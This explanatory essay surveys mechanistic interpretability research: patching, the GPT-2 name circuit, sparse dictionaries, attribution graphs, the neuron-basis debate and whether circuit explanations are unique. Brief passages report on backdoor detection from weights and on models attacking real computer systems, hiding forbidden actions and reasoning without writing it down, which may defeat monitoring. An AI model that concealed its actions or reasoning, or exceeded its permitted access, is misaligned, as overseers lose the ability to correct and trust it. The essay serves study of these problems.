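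| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third cuts the work by a further factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points, although the models are just as accurate as before. The guarantee drops because the proof leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof must assume that whatever it doesn't explain pushes towards a wrong answer. When it assumes this about several parts of the model at once, the assumed errors compound until they are far larger than the real ones. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

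The test is sensitive to whether an account is true. Among proofs of the same kind, those for models whose weights fitted the simple account more closely gave better guarantees. But a weak guarantee doesn't necessarily mean weak understanding, because someone may know exactly what a model does and still be unable to prove that the leftover irregularities are harmless.

### Language models that read weights

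In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could read a printout of a small network's weights and name the game the network had learned to play, without running the network. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. Given shuffled weights, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

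However, the prompt said what kind of object each input stood for and where it was on a ten-by-ten board. A person can therefore plot the first layer's weights in colour and see a rough map of the game. Goworek and colleagues also trained a network on their own version of Whac-A-Mole. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it said the player collected moles by stepping on them, when the player actually had to whack them using the action that does nothing in other games.

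In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures with four classes of vehicle and six of animal, and Claude identified the dataset with 90% confidence. Ahmed then renumbered the classifier's outputs, which left its accuracy unchanged. Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, so automobile and truck became deer and horse. It was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. When given a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate, Claude described animal photographs and called the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and did not check whether Claude could calculate a network's output for a given input.

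*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports a similar mixture. Claude examined the middle layers of three small language models, trained respectively on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English, and identified the training text as English in all 15 runs. In the same runs, with Python available for calculations, it correctly identified an attention head that copies earlier text. It was better at finding a recognisable mechanism than at identifying the training text. Kundu also found that even the most compact text format needed 2.6 tokens per weight, so printing a 32-billion-weight model would take more than 80 billion tokens.

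The most relevant result for checking whether a model is safe comes from Goworek and colleagues, who trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. They then asked Astra to distinguish each one from a clean model by its weights. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts when the poisoned examples were included throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they were included only at the end. It never found the keyword or described what the model would do. An inspector could use such a detection to decide which model to examine, but not to explain what was wrong with it.

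### Models built to be readable

Developers can also avoid the problem by building a model that people can read from the start. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommended this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a complicated model on every input could replace the model. A simplified explanation that doesn't always match must be wrong about some cases, and in a courtroom one of those may be the defendant's. Rudin also says that readable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities. One example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the reoffending score. Anyone reading the rules can see that sex is a factor and object to it.

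Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that a good enough description of how networks work would let people write one directly, without training. Astra can now write networks this way for the video game Breakout. Only about 4% of their 20,486 weights are nonzero, and they work by predicting where the ball will land and moving the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate one of these networks back into ordinary code, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Images and text are harder. When the team asked Astra for networks that recognise handwritten digits, without showing it any of the images, the networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. A trained network of the same size reached 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average picture of each digit reached 82%.

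In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, they could isolate a small circuit and say what its parts did. Making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models offered a better balance between interpretability and capability, but the team found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, around a thousandth of the number in a 32-billion-weight model.

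## How researchers turn weights into a mechanism

A *mechanistic explanation* is a causal explanation that names internal parts of a model and what each does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such explanations, rarely begin by reading weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. Researchers do most of the checking by intervening on the network, and they often use the same interventions to find the parts.

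### Patching

The standard intervention is *patching*, copying activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher picks a behaviour narrow enough to score, then writes pairs of inputs that differ only in the one thing the behaviour should depend on. They run the model on both inputs and store the activations. Then they run the first input again, replacing one part's activation with its value from the second input and computing the rest of the run from there. If the output changes, that part carried information about the difference between the inputs.

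After repeating this for every part, the researcher keeps the parts with large effects and infers each one's role from what it responds to and what it changes later in the network. They then design new interventions that should fail if those roles are wrong.

Measuring the change in output takes a number. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, before it turns the scores into probabilities. If one answer is right and another is wrong, the logit difference D is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The effect of patching part *h* is then:

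Effect(*h*) = D(first input, with *h*'s activation from the second input) − D(first input)

In an invented example, a model gives the right answer, "Mary", a logit of 15.0 and the wrong answer, "John", 11.5, so the difference D is 3.5. If patching one part lowers the logit for "Mary" to 13.8 and leaves "John" unchanged, D falls to 2.3, an effect of −1.2. A negative effect means the part had been raising the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's, and a positive effect means the reverse.

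The second input limits what the experiment can detect. If both sentences mention a store, patching won't reveal the parts that deal with stores, because their activations will be much the same in both runs.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known worked example. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification.

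Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Accuracy on the task depends on the prompts and the scoring, though, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model.

For the contrasting inputs, Wang and colleagues swapped in three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name appears twice, so neither earlier name is the obvious answer. They then used a refined form of patching that changes only what one head passes directly to another part of the model. This let them trace the computation backwards from the output.

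Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the output. Three of them attended mostly to "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names, the team calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers.

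But a head that copies names could also copy "John". Patching one step further back revealed four heads that direct the name movers' attention away from "John", and patching another step back revealed heads that detect that "John" is repeated. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
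| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" forward by one word |
| Induction | Second "John" | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final "to" | Read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
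| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Take over the copying if the name movers are off |

The S-inhibition heads mark both the name "John" and the position where it first appears as ones to avoid, but the position matters more, which would have been hard to guess from the outside. When the team altered these heads directly, the logit difference fell. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads so that only the position information was wrong produced at least 88% of that drop, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8%.

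To find out how much the 26 heads explain together, Wang and colleagues switched off all the others by replacing their activations with averages over the contrasting sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it, while the odds fell from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1. They describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, but this counts every head separately at every token position. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. They also left the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers, running. GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs, and the account does not cover what they contribute.

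The recovery figure is also a weaker test than it looks. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the larger circuit did. But it omits heads that can take over the copying. When the team switched off all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Testing the name movers only by removing them would therefore have led researchers to conclude that they hardly matter.

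The team therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. They stayed close when the team removed randomly chosen heads or whole groups, but when it used a search designed to find mismatches, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's whole effect. Later researchers found that how good the circuit appears depends on details of the test.

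The circuit did pass one different kind of test. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The team concedes that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

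Researchers now use the same circuit to test AI agents that search for mechanisms automatically. The agents may have read about this circuit, and reciting it is no evidence that they could find a new one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main groups of heads and credits the work to Anthropic, although most of Wang's team were at Redwood Research.

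### Sparse dictionaries

The architecture defines attention heads as separate parts, but in the MLP layers the obvious parts are single neurons, and early results made it look hopeless to interpret those one at a time. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it seems to have several unrelated functions.

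The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates it with three neurons. The first and second neurons firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 512 neurons form 130,816.

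If that is how networks store concepts, the useful parts are *features*, patterns in the activations that stand for something recognisable. A *sparse dictionary* is a list of such patterns. It rewrites the activations at one point in the network as a sum:

activations = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ* + error

Each *d* is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present on this input. Researchers train a second, smaller network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to find patterns that keep the error small while nearly all the *f*s are zero. Allowing more patterns at once reduces the error but makes each activation harder to interpret.

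Suppose three neurons have activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and the "cat" pattern is (1, 1, 0). At a strength of 0.85, the pattern accounts for (0.85, 0.85, 0) and leaves an error of (0.05, −0.05, 0.1). A researcher who describes the activations only as "cat" omits this error, but the next layer still receives it and may use it.

In October 2023 *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, described the use of a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model. Larger models proved harder to interpret. In 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague. For example, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

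### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists the features present at one point in a network, but not how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, two Anthropic papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a method for tracing these links. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with trained features that read from one layer and write to later ones. They then drew an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each arrow has a number showing how much one node contributed to another.

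For instance, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph runs from Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for producing a capital to lead to "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not respond this way. The researchers also traced other behaviours, including how the model solved an addition problem, where the graph showed a different method from the one the model described.

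The features do not reproduce the MLP layers exactly. To make each graph match the real model on its prompt, the researchers added the remaining difference back in as *error nodes*, which affect the output but have no interpretation. Without this correction, the feature-based version of an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The method also takes the attention patterns from the real run as given, so a graph may show information moving from one word to another without explaining why the heads attended there. In the GPT-2 circuit, that would leave out most of what the S-inhibition heads do.

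The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to what a graph would show about an arbitrary prompt.

### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, a dispute began over whether dictionaries had ever been necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that networks' own neurons are mostly understandable and that the field, including Cammarata, misread the evidence to the contrary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. Cammarata now interprets that neuron as detecting a V shape shared by cats' faces and car fronts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while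 rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire such mixtures by branching out from one starting point. A neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated things only because they seldom occur together. Cammarata also blames architecture. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

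To interpret a neuron in a language model, researchers gather text on which it fires, look for one description that covers that text, and study the neuron's connections where the text alone is puzzling. AI tools help them read the text. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *poles*, because neurons in current models can have strong activations of either sign. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

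Whether a neuron seems to do one job depends partly on how broadly that job is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations also include other voyages and steam engines, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out, on closer inspection, to respond to related ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example of a neuron that fired on "pr" and also on strings of encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words when decoded. But a determined reader can find something in common between the items on almost any list, and a loose enough description would make every neuron seem to do one job.

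Mowshowitz also warns against the comparison that drew the most excitement, which was with a 2023 result from Cammarata's project at OpenAI. That project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, with different tools and a different standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata later sampled 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about 70% had one main meaning. Most of the rise from 1.7% therefore comes from changes in how people examine neurons, which could be better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

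Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper that Goodfire published on 10 November, reduce the room for generous reading by testing whether descriptions predict anything. They worked on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. First they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9%. Next, for each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped its firings by these connections instead of by topic. Most neurons had one such group, or one that far outweighed the rest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron and put it to the test:

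- Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
- Agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these. A neuron might respond only to offside decisions, and the description "football" would still separate the passages that activate it from random text. Simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, so it can be small even when the change on rare inputs is large, and those inputs may be the ones that matter for safety. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons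 are polysemantic.

Cammarata's view has support from outside Goodfire. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as dictionary features do, and had traced circuits through the neurons. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since it allows a neuron to represent cats in one text and cars in another. But it may be enough for tracing a single output, because researchers can then treat the neuron's contribution on that input as one thing.

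Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. For example, when a neuron for pointed objects fires together with one for socks, it might be part of a plan to take over the world.

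### Why labels are not enough

The problem in the socks example would remain even if every label were correct, because labels don't show how the parts combine. The first bank's loan scorer adds together a quantity for income and a quantity for missed payments. Suppose a second bank's scorer has the same inputs but refuses anyone with a missed payment, whatever their income. An inspector could correctly label one part of each scorer "income" and another "missed payments", but those labels wouldn't show that an applicant with a high income and one missed payment would get a loan only from the first bank.

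The GPT-2 circuit has the same structure. "Copies names" accurately describes a name mover, but the description would apply equally if the model answered "John" instead of "Mary". The model answers "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, which a researcher can find by patching the route between them. Tigges and colleagues study connections, but mostly to establish what one neuron does. Explaining a whole behaviour also requires working out how neurons combine, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

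Two very different figures in the dispute can therefore both be reasonable. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure is more a rhetorical estimate than a measurement, but someone could have good labels for 90% of a model's neurons and still be able to explain hardly any of what the model does with them.

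### What a mechanistic explanation has to be

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions. The explanations must be *model-level*, which means they are about the network itself and not the product or institution around it. They must be *ontic*, referring to things that are really in the network rather than merely satisfying a listener. They must also be *causal-mechanistic*, following the steps from input to output, and *falsifiable*.

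The account of the GPT-2 circuit is a mechanistic explanation. It names heads that exist, follows information from one to the next, and predicted that a second "Mary" would cause errors, which could have proved false. The finding that GPT-4 counted to 30 better than to 29 because people write "30" more often is causal and falsifiable, but it isn't mechanistic because it skips the steps between that cause and the behaviour. An unlabelled trace of every multiplication includes the steps but doesn't explain them.

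Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. They also conjecture, roughly, that people can come to understand the explanations that matter, which they call the principle of *explanatory optimism*. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true, but they don't claim to have proved it. A network could rely on concepts that no human has, and researchers would then have to learn those concepts before they could label anything.

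### The case against the project

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the optimism is unwarranted. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour arises from many weak interactions. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a description short enough for a person to grasp could capture such a model. They also cite a decade of methods, including sparse autoencoders, that attracted excitement and then disappointed. In one case, Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when they changed the format of the questions.

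Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working from the top down. Researchers would look across a model's activations as a whole for patterns that correlate with, for example, honesty, and learn to monitor and adjust those patterns without tracing how the neurons produce them.

Defenders of the mechanistic approach can again reply that explaining one behaviour doesn't require describing the whole model, and that the GPT-2 circuit fits in a table. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that explaining even this behaviour, in a very small model, took 26 heads, and the explanation still failed the hardest test. I think they had the stronger argument on the evidence up to their essay. Since then, Goodfire's agents have written and tested neuron descriptions with little human effort, so months of work on a single behaviour now counts less heavily against the method.

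The top-down approach is also limited in what it can explain. Researchers can use a pattern that accompanies dishonesty as a warning sign, but to learn why it appeared, they have to look for what produced it. The two approaches compete for researchers' time more than they contradict each other. Weather forecasters similarly track pressure fronts instead of molecules, but rely on physics to know when the fronts will behave unusually.

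### Narrower aims at the laboratories

The largest teams have been moving towards narrower aims. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's group announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence goes well, chooses those it is best placed to solve, and measures its progress by experiment.

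Disappointment with dictionaries was part of the background. Earlier in 2025 the same team had published negative results from using them on practical tasks. A *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools in the field, was better at detecting harmful requests. To build a basic probe, researchers average a model's activations over many texts on a topic to get a direction. They then measure how far a new activation points in that direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, dictionary-based attempts elsewhere at jobs such as lie detection have also generally failed to beat simpler methods. Without a practical task for comparison, the team might have kept improving its dictionaries without noticing that a simpler method worked better.

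Anthropic followed a year later. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey says the team has shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

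Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. People now monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and this may stop working as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. These investigations often require finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the context drove its decision. Investigators can sometimes do that without explaining most of the network.

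Cammarata, by contrast, suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours.

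## Whether a mechanistic explanation is unique and stable

The account of how GPT-2 small picks a name passed most of its tests, but a different account might have passed them too. *Identifiability* means that only one explanation passes the tests for validity. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values.

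Having several explanations for a behaviour is often not a problem. One person can explain a cash register by the rules of addition and another by its wiring, and both can be right. Identifiability fails when two explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, conflict. They might involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different neurons.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

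Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in a network small enough for an exhaustive search. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The researchers first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

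Next they read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Working layer by layer, they took each neuron's activations for every combination of its inputs and listed every way of dividing those activations into 0s and 1s that produced a gate. Where several divisions worked, each one started a separate reading. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, and 45,543 in total.

The paper also lists all 24 readings of one circuit in another network of the same design. One of the circuit's neurons computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) if the cutoff between 0 and 1 is an activation of −0.003, but NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0) if the cutoff is 0.321. When exactly one input is 1, the neuron's output is therefore 1 in the first reading and 0 in the second. The gates assigned to later neurons also differ between the two readings, so the circuit computes XOR in both.

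The totals overstate the disagreement. Those 24 readings use only six different sets of cut-offs, and otherwise differ only on input combinations that never occur. For example, one later neuron receives the NAND and NOR signals. NOR can't be 1 while NAND is 0, so "OR" and "copy the NAND signal" describe the same behaviour. The six remaining readings still differ in the function they assign to the first neuron.

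Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values. They tested each match by patching those neurons, and accepted it only if the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. After they set aside matches contained in larger ones, 159 remained, including some for each algorithm.

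In networks trained on various logic functions, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are minimums, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

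Such networks have far more capacity than a single logic function needs, which probably increases the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, and then levelled off. Language models learn many tasks, so their mechanisms may be more tightly constrained. But the same search still found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Preferring the smallest circuit did not yield a unique explanation either.

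### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the name-picking task in GPT-2 small. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and shared only 96. Both are good explanations by the usual tests, since each gave the right name every time with all other connections set to zero, and removing either one left the rest of the model at about chance.

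Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Leaving out the penalty made little difference, with 20 of 6,560 connections appearing in every circuit.

They also found a circuit of just three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. It picked the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Wang and colleagues classed this attention head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head presumably attends to all the words equally and so lowers the repeated name's score twice. That would give the right answer without the heads that normally steer attention away from "John". If so,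 a circuit that works in isolation may use a different method from the full model.

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as a real, causally relevant part of the model, but not as the only mechanism for the task.

The same question arises for single neurons. Cammarata's essay describes removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change needs in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons in each of three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets, replacing each subset's activations with those from a simpler question, who the film's main character is. The smallest subset that made each model prefer "Simba" had four, seven and eight neurons respectively.

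Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on its own. This happened mostly when the model had been unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

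### Would two analysts file the same statement?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a provider might offer a circuit as evidence. An auditor could rely on it only if a second competent analyst, using the same model and tools, would produce a compatible circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often that happens for GPT-2 small on the name-picking task.

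An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose a search objective, a way of switching parts off, contrasting inputs, a measure of success, a threshold, the prompt wording and a random sample of prompts. Mahale took the options for each choice from published implementations and fixed the plan in advance. The plan contained 18,480 combinations of these choices, but one of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. Of those, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a statement about which layers it mainly involves and how large it is.

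| Main layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The commonest statement places the behaviour in the early layers, and the second commonest places it in the late layers. If two analysts each picked one of these settings at random, the chance that their statements would differ is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

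1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + …) = 0.732

Mahale proposes a rule, called *filability*, for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. The analyst declares every defensible setting, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports the share of settings that produce the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%, but here it was 41.1%. A regulator can apply the rule without deciding which setting is correct.

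Agreeing on one choice in advance would not have prevented disagreement. The measure of success mattered most, but fixing it still left a 59.4% chance of disagreement. Even the vaguest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, differed 39.5% of the time.

Much of the conflict comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections depending on the settings. A circuit of 10 connections near the output could be part of a circuit of 10,000 concentrated in the early layers, yet the statements about the two would seem to contradict each other. Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements. The chance of disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about location.

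The circuits were also more stable than random circuits of the same size. Their full statements differed for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for the random circuits, so the search results are not just chance. But random circuits of 1,000 connections or more all produce the same statement, because they touch every component. An analyst could therefore meet the filability rule with a statement that is stable only because it is uninformative.

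The study covers one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m, a language model with a different architecture, was planned but had not been run as of August 2026. Mahale designed the map from circuits to statements by hand, although other ways of dividing circuits by size gave similar rates of disagreement, from 70% to 77%. The threshold rejected more circuits under some measures of success than others, so one of the four measures accounts for just over half of the remaining results.

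### Different circuits doing the same work

Two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task, in which a model that reads "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". The study used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, and one mixed. Searching for a circuit three times per set in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

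The circuits differed between bands and between repeated searches on the same band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three repeats. When connections specific to one set were added to the shared core, they helped on the other sets 81–97% as much as on their own, which suggests that connections found only for rare words, for example, did little that was special to rare words. In every model but the smallest, connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and patching activations between runs on different bands worked almost perfectly.

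A test that never detects a difference would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues also tested models designed to contain a real one. They trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits found for the two rules overlapped much less than those found in repeated searches for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

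The evidence from pretrained models covers one model family and mostly one task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. It also doesn't settle whether a model contains several independent mechanisms that produce the answer or one redundant mechanism from which the searches select different parts.

Mahale treats this study as the strongest objection to the filing results and responds by measuring how often the GPT-2 circuits succeed and fail on the same sentences, as they should if they were interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed about 60% of the time, but given their accuracy, chance alone would produce nearly all of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

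This answer is weaker than it looks. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were about 51% accurate, barely better than chance. They can't all be versions of one working mechanism, but they are also poor explanations of a model that nearly always gets the task right. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate, so the low kappa among them depends on which few sentences each one got wrong.

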